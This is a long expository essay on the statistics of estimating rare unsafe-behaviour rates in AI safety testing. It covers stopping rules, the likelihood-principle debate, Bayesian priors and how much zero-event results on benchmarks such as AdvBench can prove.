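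All of these guarantees require a fixed number of events, so the average number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p. This is unavoidable with ordinary trials, because an evaluator who runs far fewer than 1/p of them will usually see no events, just as they would if the rate were a thousand times lower.

### Tests that might never end

A fixed-success test never ends if the model never produces the behaviour, and the evaluator can't tell whether the behaviour will never occur or just hasn't occurred yet. Every practical version therefore needs a cap on the number of trials, which makes it a truncated fixed-success test.

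Capping the number of trials changes which estimate is unbiased. Mendo credits Girshick and colleagues with a general method, published in 1946, for finding unbiased estimates under rules like this one. If the r-th event ends the test on trial N, the evaluator uses (r − 1)/(N − 1). If the test reaches its cap of n trials with k events, the evaluator uses k/n. Over many tests, these estimates average exactly p. They don't help with a pass/fail test that stops at the first event, because the estimate is zero unless that event came on the first trial. For such a test, the trial count and the reason for stopping are more informative than any unbiased estimate.

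The cap also weakens the guarantee of precision. With a target of 100 events and a cap of one million trials, an evaluator can expect a relative standard error of about 10% only if the rate is at least 1 in 10,000. Chen deals with this by requiring only that the estimate be within a chosen *absolute* margin or a chosen *relative* margin of the true rate. By Chen's formulas, if those margins are 1 in a million and 10%, with 95% confidence, the test stops at 839 events or after about 76 million trials, whichever comes first. It takes about 839,000 trials on average if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and the full 76 million if the behaviour never appears.

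The standard formula would require about 1.8 trillion trials to meet the absolute margin alone, because it has to allow for every possible rate. Chen's version needs about 24,000 times fewer trials, but it gives up relative precision for the rarest behaviours. If the true rate is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero meets its requirement.

### Predicting the first unsafe response

A company might want to know how many responses a model is likely to give to a particular prompt before an unsafe one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), Davidov, Feldman and colleagues call this number the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. For each prompt they use a truncated fixed-success rule with r = 1, sampling responses until one is unsafe or the prompt reaches its cap. They borrow methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics used when, for example, some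 patients are still alive at the end of a study.

The first unsafe response to a single prompt gives little information about that prompt's rate. The method therefore learns from many prompts at once and predicts a lower bound on the wait for that response instead of estimating a rate. It aims for the first unsafe response to come no earlier than the bound for 90% of new prompts.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from a collection built to provoke toxic language. They used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, because the experiment needed about 30 million responses. A toxicity classifier decided which responses were unsafe. They trained a second model on about 25 million of the responses, 500 for each of roughly 50,000 prompts, to predict the wait for an unsafe response from the text of the prompt.

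Such predictions can be wrong, so the researchers corrected them using a separate fifth of the prompts and a limited budget. They capped sampling for each prompt based on its predicted wait, then decided at random whether to test it. Prompts with long predicted waits would use more of the budget, so they were less likely to be selected, and each one selected counted for more in the correction. The caps could depend on the prompt but not on the responses. If the researchers had extended sampling for a prompt because its responses looked suspicious, the guarantee would have failed.

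Over five runs at each budget, the corrected bounds held for close to 90% of prompts, with little variation between runs. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious. A simpler scheme, which drew every cap at random regardless of the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. With larger budgets, the main method gave longer, more useful bounds.

The 90% figure applies to prompts as a whole. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a group picked out afterwards, such as the prompts with the longest bounds, which a company would most like to call safe. The figure also depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones and on the classifier being right.

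The bounds also could not reach 2,400 responses. A prompt with an event rate of p has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe response within about 0.105/p responses, which equals 2,400 when p is about 1 in 23,000. In this experiment, the method could not have distinguished a prompt with that rate from one with a rate of 1 in a million, although the paper mentions such rates as a reason for the work.

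### Stopping when the estimate looks precise

Another way to save trials is to stop once the uncertainty is small enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a free tool that does this, optstop, in August 2026. After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains a stated share of the posterior distribution. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) used 97% intervals and stopped when the interval was narrower than five percentage points. A second rule stops the test if the interval is no longer shrinking much. If neither rule stops the test, it runs to its full planned length, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

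Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (yes/no, graded and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened result with the full one. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and by 59% to 84% for yes/no scores, the kind that matters for counting events. The shortened and full scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average.

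A difference of 0.6 percentage points is trivial for a model that answers half the questions correctly, but it is six times an event rate of 1 in 1,000. The lowest success rate among the nine settings was about 5%, so they provide no evidence about rates far below 1%.

Pilditch recognised the danger of stopping before a rare success appears. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the real interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the test ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

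This is an improvement, but the simulation applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, while the released version applies it only below 1%. If optstop checks the same estimate it reports, the estimate of 2.7% at trial 120 would not have activated the safeguard under the released settings, and the test would have stopped there.

Even when the safeguard works, an absolute width is poorly suited to very small rates. In a simplified version where every trial has the same event rate and the prior is flat, the 97% interval is already narrower than five percentage points after 68 trials without an event, and narrower than one after 348. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 71% chance that 348 trials contain no event. The tool's actual model is more cautious, but even 910 trials would contain no event 40% of the time at that rate, and 91% of the time at 1 in 10,000. The interval would be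 narrow in percentage points but still include rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Setting a smaller width only partly solves the problem. To keep its calculations stable, optstop limits the success rate for each yes/no question to between 0.25% and 99.75%. Its estimate for the whole test is an average of these rates, so it cannot fall below about 1 in 400. If a behaviour's true rate were 1 in 10,000, the estimate would be at least 25 times too high, however many trials the evaluator ran. Overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it, but the limit would hide any improvement from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. AISI built the tool mainly to measure what models can do, and the savings look sound for that purpose.

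Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that most stopping rules use absolute precision, but relative precision is valuable when the scale of the answer is unknown. The two can require very different numbers of trials. For a 97% interval to be as narrow as the rate itself, an evaluator needs about 19 events, which takes about 190,000 trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

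Two sets of simulations from May 2026 show that a rule can fail when the interval width it permits is larger than the rate in question. In *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), a rule could declare a rate to be below 0.5% only after the interval was narrower than two percentage points and the estimate had settled down. When the true rate was 1%, the rule still falsely declared it to be below 0.5% in 46.6% of tests. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) instead calculates the number of trials from the limit being tested. Its rule requires 598 consecutive trials without an event to declare a rate below 0.5%. At a true rate of 1%, that happens about 0.25% of the time.

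## Does the evidence itself depend on the stopping rule?

Team A and Team B have identical logs, with one event on the last of 1,000 trials, but the standard methods give them different upper bounds. Some statisticians find this absurd, because the same things happened in both tests. Others find it reasonable, because the two plans had different chances of producing a misleading result. Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the *likelihood principle*.

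### The likelihood principle

Under this principle, all the evidence that a test provides about the event rate is in its likelihood function, and two results with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence, even if they come from tests with different designs. Team A's likelihood function is 1,000 times Team B's at every value of p, and this factor cancels in any comparison of two rates. For either team, the result is about 11 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 200.

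*Principles for Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bath, proves that the same is true for a very wide range of stopping rules. The probability of a particular log is the probability of its results, multiplied by the probability that the evaluator chose to continue after each earlier trial and to stop after the last. If those choices depend only on the results so far, their probabilities do not involve p. The proof does not require the trials to be independent. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore accept the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that the evidence is the same whichever of these rules the evaluator followed.

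Bayesians who use the same prior for both tests follow these principles automatically, because they reach the same posterior. Inference based on p-values violates them. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard illustration. Someone who wants to know whether a coin favours heads tosses it 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss.

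If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin gives nine or more heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the chance that the third tail takes 12 tosses or more. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033

At the usual 5% level, only the second experimenter can declare the coin biased. If h is the probability of heads, the likelihood functions for the first and second experimenters are 220 · h⁹ · (1 − h)³ and 55 · h⁹ · (1 − h)³. Under either plan, a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior gives a probability of about 4.6% that the coin does not favour heads.

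### Six flies in a hundred

The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage described a similar case at a meeting in London in 1959. An experimenter sees six red-eyed flies among 100 and then stops, feeling that this is enough to overthrow a theory that about 1% of flies have red eyes. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the discussion, and *Rethinking the Foundations of Statistics* quotes the case.

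Dennis Lindley, who later co-wrote the coin example, asked whether anyone at the meeting wanted estimates that took account of the stopping rule. According to *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, Maurice Bartlett gave a partial answer. If six flies in a fixed sample of 100 have red eyes, the natural estimate of the rate p is 6/100, and it is unbiased. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the sixth red-eyed fly, 100/6 would be an unbiased estimate of 1/p, but Haldane's formula gives 5/99, or about 5.05%, as an unbiased estimate of p.

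This is a weak reason to think the evidence differs, and Bartlett had already agreed that unbiased estimates are unimportant. Under either plan, the likelihood function is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁹⁴, and the result is about 357 times as probable at a rate of 6% as at 1%. Even the p-value against the 1% theory is about 0.05% under both plans, because getting at least six successes in 100 trials is the same event as reaching the sixth success within 100 trials.

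Savage's experimenter stopped when he felt he had enough data, not after a fixed number of trials or successes. Nobody can calculate a p-value from his data without knowing which other results would have led him to stop, but a Bayesian analysis doesn't require that information.

### Birnbaum's theorem

Most statisticians who use p-values are not Bayesians, so a Bayesian argument for the likelihood principle gives them little reason to change. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published an argument that derived the likelihood principle without priors, from two other principles that most of these statisticians already accepted.

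*Sufficiency* concerns results from a single experiment. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on p. In a fixed sample of 1,000 trials, the number of events is sufficient. If there was one event, it is equally likely to have occurred on any trial, whatever p is. By the sufficiency principle, two results with the same sufficient summary carry the same evidence.

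*Conditionality* concerns experiments chosen at random. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, describes a laboratory with two voltmeters, one accurate to ±0.01 and the other to ±0.05. Each is free about half the time, and a scientist uses whichever is available. A scientist who uses the better one should report its accuracy, not an average of the two. The conditionality principle is that if a process unrelated to p selects an experiment, the evidence is the same as if that experiment had been the only one available.

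Birnbaum's argument can be applied to the two teams as follows:

1. Suppose that an evaluator tosses a fair coin to choose between Team A's plan and Team B's, carries out the chosen plan, and records both the plan and the result.
2. By conditionality, if the coin selects Team A's plan and the result is one event in 1,000 trials, the evidence is the same as Team A's.
3. By conditionality again, if the coin selects Team B's plan and the first event comes on trial 1,000, the evidence is the same as Team B's.
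4. Now summarise both of these results as "one event in 1,000 trials, plan not stated", and leave every other result as it is. Given this summary, the probability that the coin had selected Team A's plan is 1,000/1,001, whatever p is. The summary is therefore sufficient, and the two results carry the same evidence.
5. Team A's evidence is therefore the same as Team B's.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. *Principles for Statistical Inference* gives a simpler version, which Birnbaum published in 1972. Instead of a fair coin, the evaluator uses a device that selects Team A's plan with probability 1/1,001. The two results then have the same probability at every value of p. This version replaces sufficiency with the weaker assumption that two results of one experiment carry the same evidence if they are equally probable at every value of p.

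### Objections to the proof

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014) that the proof changes its method of calculation partway through. She accepts the sufficiency and conditionality principles but denies that the likelihood principle follows from them. Take the claim that the event rate is below 1 in 250, for which Team A's p-value is 9.1% and Team B's is 1.8%. The p-value for the coin-toss experiment as a whole is the average of the two, about 5.5%. On Mayo's reading, sufficiency makes the two results equivalent because both receive this average. But conditionality requires the evaluator to use the p-value for the test that was actually run, either 9.1% or 1.8%, so the results are no longer equivalent.

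Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, work through the same kind of mixture and trace the disagreement to how sufficiency is defined. Mayo applies the sufficiency principle to the output of a formula, whereas Birnbaum applied it to the conclusion a person finally draws. In Birnbaum's version, the two results must lead to the same conclusion, but that conclusion need not be the average. Someone who reports 9.1% if the coin lands one way and 1.8% if it lands the other breaks the principle by drawing different conclusions from results with the same sufficient summary.

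Dawid (2014) makes a similar complaint about conditionality in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, pointing out that Birnbaum required two conclusions to match without saying which should change if they differ. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from Mayo's version of conditionality, but calls that version a straw man. Mayo (2014) replies in *Rejoinder* that the definition is Birnbaum's own, including his instruction to ignore the structure of the mixture, and that Dawid calls the theorem sound without identifying an error in her criticism.

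Peña and Berger's logic seems right. If each result has one evidential meaning, and the first result means the same as the second and the second the same as the third, then the first means the same as the third. However, their reading makes the sufficiency principle a much stronger assumption than it looks. In the coin-toss experiment, it requires the evaluator to treat two results as equivalent while knowing that they came from different stopping rules. Someone who thinks that stopping rules affect the evidence has no reason to accept this.

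Such a person can restrict sufficiency to experiments that are not mixtures. The statistician John Kalbfleisch proposed this in 1975, according to Bjørnstad (2014), another comment on Mayo's paper with the same title. Dawid calls such restrictions logically sound but says that they reek of "adhockery", and warns that the stopping rule may still be irrelevant under them.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects to the chain of equivalences. If one evaluator plans a single trial and sees an event, and another plans to stop at the first event and sees it on trial 1, both likelihood functions are p. Neither sufficiency nor conditionality links these two results directly, so the proof has to link them through an invented experiment. Evans compares this to students who have had a professor in common. Ann may share one with Bob, and Bob another with Carol, though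 Ann and Carol share none. Peña and Berger reply that carrying the same evidence is a form of equality, which does pass along a chain.

Evans has a stronger point about the general form of conditionality, which covers any random feature whose probabilities do not depend on the unknown quantity. An experiment can have two such features. In Evans's example, an estimate is right half the time if the statistician conditions on one of them, and a third of the time if they condition on the other. Peña and Berger accept that this is a real difficulty for frequentists, who judge a method by how often it goes wrong in repeated use. But Birnbaum's proof needs only the coin-toss form of conditionality, where the problem does not arise.

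Birnbaum himself gave up the likelihood principle. Mayo reports in the rejoinder that by 1968 he found it plausible only for comparing two values chosen in advance, and in 1975 he wrote of "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He objected that it allowed interpretations of data that were very likely to be seriously misleading. In his last paper he proposed that a method should rarely find strong evidence for one hypothesis over another when the second is true, and should find it much more often when the first is true. This condition depends on the probabilities of results that did not occur.

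### Are intentions evidence?

The popular argument for ignoring the stopping rule concerns what goes on in the experimenter's head. Savage first heard it in 1952 from the British statistician George Barnard. The design of a sequential experiment is whatever the experimenter really intended to do, Barnard argued, and nobody else can see an intention. Savage told the London meeting that he had at first thought the stopping rule principle "so patently wrong" that it was a scandal to advance it. He now thought it "so patently right" that he could hardly believe anyone resisted it. (He added that he had never been comfortable with the argument from intentions, and relied instead on the fact that p-values conflict with every possible prior.)

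James Berger and Robert Wolpert, whose 1988 book is the main defence of the likelihood principle, use the argument from intentions more freely. In their example, quoted by Lindsey (1997) in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, an experimenter forgets to record the stopping rule and then dies. Berger and Wolpert find it unappealing that the analyst should have to guess the rule before interpreting perfectly good data.

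Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, gives a similar example of a dishonest researcher who runs 46 trials, as planned, and gets 29 successes. The p-value against an even chance is 0.052, just too high to publish. If the researcher claims to have planned to stop at the 17th failure, the p-value falls to 0.036. Other laboratories will not expose the lie by repeating the experiment, because the researcher has not altered any results.

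A similar lie could make an AI model look safer. Suppose Team A ran its planned 1,000 trials and saw its only event on trial 800. Its honest upper bound would be about 0.47%. If it deleted the last 200 trials, none of which had an event, and claimed to have stopped at the first event, its bound would fall to about 0.37%. A Bayesian's upper bound with a flat prior would instead rise from 0.47% to 0.59%.

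An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the stopping rule in advance. Sprenger objects that no published rule covers everything that might end an experiment, such as running out of money or a technical fault. In tests of AI models, the script that runs the trials can include the stopping rule, and a dated copy shows what the evaluator planned. This makes Sprenger's objection less persuasive for these tests, though it still applies when someone interrupts the script.

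Mayo rejects the argument from intentions. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (Mayo, 2013) retells a joke that Bayesians enjoy, in which an analyst announces a significant result, withdraws it on learning that the experimenter had meant to keep going until the result was significant, and then reinstates it on learning that the experimenter had planned that sample size all along. Mayo replies that experimenters choose every part of a design intentionally, but taking the design into account doesn't mean taking their thoughts into account. The stopping rule determines which results were possible, and so how easily the test could have produced a misleading one.

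For Mayo, data support a claim only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. She calls this the *severity* of the test. Suppose both teams claim a rate below 1 in 250, but the true rate is exactly 1 in 250. Team A's plan would produce a less reassuring result than the actual one 90.9% of the time, and Team B's would do so 98.2% of the time. On this view, Team B's claim has passed a harder test. A programmer could check these figures without knowing either team's private intentions, by running each plan many times on simulated trials.

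Defenders of the likelihood principle accept the percentages. Bjørnstad writes that the principle is "simply not about method evaluation", and that how a method performs in repeated use remains important. Sprenger holds that stopping rules matter when someone plans an experiment, because they affect its cost and its chances of error, but not when someone interprets the data. In the rejoinder, Mayo denies that planning and interpretation can be separated in this way, because a result is only as trustworthy as the method's ability to reveal mistakes.

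Whether the evidence depends on the stopping rule is the central question, and further calculation cannot settle it. Someone judging one model from one test log can reasonably ask why it matters when testing would have stopped if the results had been different. But a regulator who applies the same rule to hundreds of models has to consider how often it leads to errors, because the error rate determines how many unacceptable models pass, whatever the regulator thinks about evidence.

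### Barnard changes his mind

By the time of the London meeting, after years of letters from Bartlett, Barnard no longer believed that the stopping rule was always irrelevant. He still thought it was irrelevant when the investigator was choosing among hypotheses that had all been specified. But he thought it was relevant when the question was whether the data agreed with a single hypothesis and nobody had specified the alternatives, so that Bayes' theorem could not be used to compare them.

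His example was an investigator of extrasensory perception who vows to continue testing until the results reach a significance level of one in ten thousand. Barnard would ignore the proportion of correct guesses and look at how long the investigator took to reach that level. A very long wait would be very weak evidence of extrasensory perception. Savage thought the alternatives to chance were clear enough even here, because if the subject's average score was not what chance would produce, it was presumably a little higher.

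When an evaluator estimates an event rate, the alternatives are all the values of p between 0 and 1, so on Barnard's distinction the stopping rule does not affect the evidence. But every formula for the two teams also assumes that trials are independent and that p never changes. That assumption is a single hypothesis with countless unspecified alternatives. In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman makes much the same distinction. He says the likelihood principle holds for inference within a model, provided the stopping rule depends only on the observed data, but not for checking whether the model is right.

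### What the order of the results can show

Lindsey's objections begin with this assumption of a constant rate. He imagines a statistician who plans to stop after a certain number of heads and record only the number of tails. The first toss is a head, as is every fifth toss after it, and all the others are tails. After 30 tosses there have been six heads. Six heads can fall among 30 tosses in 593,775 ways, and only five of these have the heads exactly five tosses apart. If the tosses were independent, all the arrangements would be equally likely, whatever the coin's bias. The pattern is therefore strong evidence against independence, but the statistician will lose it by recording only the number of tails.

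Lindsey argues that fixed-success and fixed-sample experiments provide different information. Someone following a fixed-success rule has to track the results as they arrive to know when to stop, whereas someone following a fixed-sample rule could toss all the coins at once and learn only the total. In Lindsey's view, the likelihood function for a fixed-success test should therefore cover the whole sequence and allow for other patterns, such as the probability of an event depending on the previous result. Likelihood functions from different designs would then seldom be proportional.

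This is a good argument for keeping the order of the results, because events in tests of AI models may well cluster, for instance if someone changes the test environment halfway through or if batches of trials share a random seed. It is a weaker argument for thinking that the stopping rule matters. Team A and Team B both kept complete logs. If they fit the same richer model to the same sequence, their likelihood functions are still proportional, because the proof in *Principles for Statistical Inference* allows each result to depend on earlier ones. The difference that worries Lindsey arises only when one evaluator recorded less than the other.

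Lindsey also complains that a strict Bayesian could not use the pattern, because if the prior gives probability only to independent trials, no data can change that. In another comment on Mayo's paper, Evans (2014) thinks that some statisticians avoid checking their models because they have been misled into believing that it violates the likelihood principle, which applies only once they have accepted a model.

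Lindsey also objects that the fixed-success rule excludes an event rate of zero, since the test would then never end. The likelihood function for a fixed-sample test includes zero, whereas Lindsey defines the fixed-success likelihood only for rates above zero. An evaluator who chooses the fixed-success rule without a cap has therefore assumed that the model is capable of the behaviour, which may be in doubt.

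Assuming that the event rate p is above zero makes little difference to the evidence. Once an event has occurred, p cannot be zero under either stopping rule. Until then, the fixed-success test is unfinished, and the likelihood after n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest at p = 0.

### When the rule matters to a Bayesian

The proof that stopping rules contribute only a constant factor requires that the decision to stop depend only on results in the log. Otherwise, the decision can itself be evidence about p. Berger and Wolpert call such a stopping rule *informative*.

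For example, suppose two evaluators test the same model in parallel, each running one trial at a time. The first has seen no event in 500 trials, and stops on hearing that the second has just seen its first event, on its own 500th trial. The first evaluator's log alone gives the likelihood function (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which peaks at p = 0. A reader who also knows why the test stopped has to multiply this function by p(1 − p)⁴⁹⁹, the probability of the second evaluator's results. The product is p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, which is the same as Team B's likelihood function and peaks at 1 in 1,000. Berger and Wolpert's remedy, which Lindsey quotes, is to count all the available observations as data, and once the second log is included, the reason for stopping adds no further information.

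A similar problem arises when the evaluator discards trials. Lindsey describes an experimenter who always looks at four results but leaves out the fourth if it is a failure. A report of one success in three trials appears to have the likelihood function p(1 − p)², but a reader who knows the rule can infer the missing failure and use p(1 − p)³. Stopping after three trials because the *third* was a failure, however, would be harmless, since the report includes that result.

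In a safety test, an evaluator has the most to gain from hiding events. If an event occurs on trial 1,001 and the evaluator ends the published log at trial 1,000, readers will use the likelihood (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ when they should use p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. With a flat prior, the 95% upper credible bound on the event rate would be about 0.30% from the published log and 0.47% from the full one. The stopping rule principle does not prevent this error, because it applies to the data the evaluator collected, not to the part they chose to publish.

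The plan can also reveal what an evaluator already believed. A team that decides to wait for 100 events probably expects to see them before its money runs out. Lindsey would include such background knowledge in the likelihood function, but Berger and Wolpert would put it in the prior, where readers can see it and disagree with it.

### One imaginary event

Both frequentist upper bounds can also be written as Bayesian ones, which makes the difference between them simple to state. The Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. To update a beta prior after k events in n trials, a Bayesian adds k to a and n − k to b. The prior's a therefore acts as a count of imaginary events, and its b as a count of imaginary uneventful trials.

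The fixed-sample bound is the 95% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which is the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The fixed-success bound is the 95% point of Beta(k, n − k), which is the posterior from a Beta(0, 0) prior. Both priors are *improper*, meaning the area under the curve is infinite, but the posteriors are proper if the log contains at least one event and one uneventful trial. The two priors differ by a factor of p, which is the likelihood of one event. Team A's bound is therefore higher than Team B's by exactly the amount that starting with one extra imaginary event would add.

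A Bayesian would object that the two bounds correspond to different priors. Either prior might be defensible as a cautious or an incautious starting point, but switching between them implies that the evaluator's prior beliefs about the model depended on the stopping rule. A frequentist doesn't need to defend either prior, because the extra event comes from guaranteeing that the bound will be too low in at most 5% of tests.

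### Priors derived from the design

Some Bayesians do change their prior with the stopping rule. They want a standard prior that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and many use a rule proposed by the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood function is expected to distinguish between nearby values of p. For independent trials, the Fisher information is

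(average number of trials) / (p(1 − p))

Under the fixed-sample rule the number of trials is always n, so Jeffreys' rule gives a prior proportional to p^(−1/2) · (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Under the fixed-success rule the average number of trials is r/p. This adds another p to the denominator of the Fisher information, and the prior becomes proportional to p^(−1) · (1 − p)^(−1/2), or Beta(0, 1/2). This prior is improper because the area under it near zero is infinite. The average number of trials depends on results that did not occur, so Jeffreys' rule violates the likelihood principle even though the updating is Bayesian.

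Wolpert shows the effect with seven successes and three failures. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true success rate is at most one half is 11.3%, whichever stopping rule the experimenter used. With Jeffreys' rule, it is 10.2% if the experimenter planned to run ten trials and 7.0% if they planned to stop at the third failure.

For the two teams, Jeffreys' rule starts Team A with half an imaginary event more than Team B:

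| Method | Team A's 95% upper bound | Team B's 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist confidence bound | 0.47% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys' rule, applied to each design | 0.39% | 0.30% |
| One flat prior for both | 0.47% | 0.47% |

The engineers' compromise of 2k + 1 degrees of freedom also gives almost exactly Team A's figure of 0.39%. The flat prior gives both teams almost the same bound as the fixed-sample rule, so ignoring the stopping rule does not always favour the less cautious answer. A Bayesian who used Beta(0, 1/2) for both teams would report about 0.30% for each. The likelihood principle requires the same answer for both teams but does not determine what that answer should be.

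Jeffreys' rule fails for a fixed-success test that has not yet produced an event. After n uneventful trials, multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives p^(−1) · (1 − p)^(n − 1/2). The area under this curve near p = 0 is infinite however large n is, so there is no posterior and no upper bound on p. With the fixed-sample prior, the same log gives a usable posterior.

A cap on the number of trials removes the problem. The average number of trials cannot exceed the cap, however small p is, so the prior near zero behaves like p^(−1/2) instead of p^(−1), and the area under it is finite. But the prior now depends on the evaluator's choice of cap. Two evaluators with the same 1,000 uneventful trials would get different posteriors if one had planned to give up at 1,000 and the other at a million.

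## What does a result of zero events establish?

When a test ends without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n under either stopping rule. If 3,000 trials are independent, resemble real use and produce no event, they support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whether they also support the claim that the model is safer than some stated alternative depends on the alternative, and support for a prediction that no event will occur once people are using the model depends largely on what the evaluator believed before testing.

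The bound does not use a prior, so it does not give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It also gives little idea of how far below 1 in 1,000 the rate might be. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete the same test without an event 74% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in a million would do so 99.7% of the time.

### Safer than what?

Safety reports often claim an improvement, for example that a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a zero-event result can support such a claim. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate, p₁, divided by its probability at the lower rate, p₀. For n trials without an event it is

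[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur's main example uses AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio for zero events is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

When both rates are small, the natural logarithm of the ratio is close to −n(p₁ − p₀), so the number of trials needed depends on the gap between the rates. Halving the odds that the higher rate is correct takes 1,386 trials without an event, and cutting those odds to a tenth takes 4,602. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same reductions take 138 and 458 trials, and AdvBench is large enough for both.

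The choice of alternative matters too. If the evaluator compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of zero, the ratio for 520 trials is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59. This is also the probability that a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass a test that allows no events. Kaur calls such a pass *false certification*, and this is how often it would happen:

| True event rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
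|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These are the probabilities that a model with the given rate passes. The share of passing models with an unacceptable rate could be much higher or lower, depending on how many unacceptable models evaluators test.

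Kaur also asks whether one event would be stronger evidence than zero events. In 520 trials, one event favours a rate of 1 in 1,000 over a rate of 1 in 2,000 by a factor of 1.54, while zero events favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.30. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the two results are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. One event is the stronger evidence for rarer behaviours and the weaker for more common ones.

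Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 100 with a rate of 1 in 200 and finds that zero events in 520 trials carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one event, on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer rate. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 would average 5.2 events in 520 trials, so seeing only one favours 1 in 200 by a factor of about 7, and seeing none favours it by about 14. Kaur notes that when the higher rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000, and the lower rate is still half of it, a single event favours the higher rate instead. Zero events therefore outweigh opposing evidence from one event only when the higher rate is between 1.33 and 2.7 in 1,000.

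### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a rate of 1 in 100, an evaluator needs 299 trials, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs 2,995 trials, but the largest suite has only 2,100.

Comparing two models is harder. If one has a rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is 14.9% with XSTest's 250 prompts, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with SafetyBench's 2,100 questions. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

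Kaur assumed the event rates, so the audit measures the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. Two of the suites do not count dangerous responses. XSTest uses safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points and includes these suites because developers cite them to support the same kind of safety claim.

These tests probably establish less than their sample sizes suggest, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template and a model tends to respond to them similarly. If each template has 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 520 prompts would then give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Readers can seldom make this correction themselves. Kaur looked through nine public documents on leading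 models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both events and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

### The limit for 100,000 trials

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, given the test's budget. For a test limited to 100,000 trials, Kaur finds that a zero-event result could at least halve the odds of a given rate against a rate half as large only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For anything rarer, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

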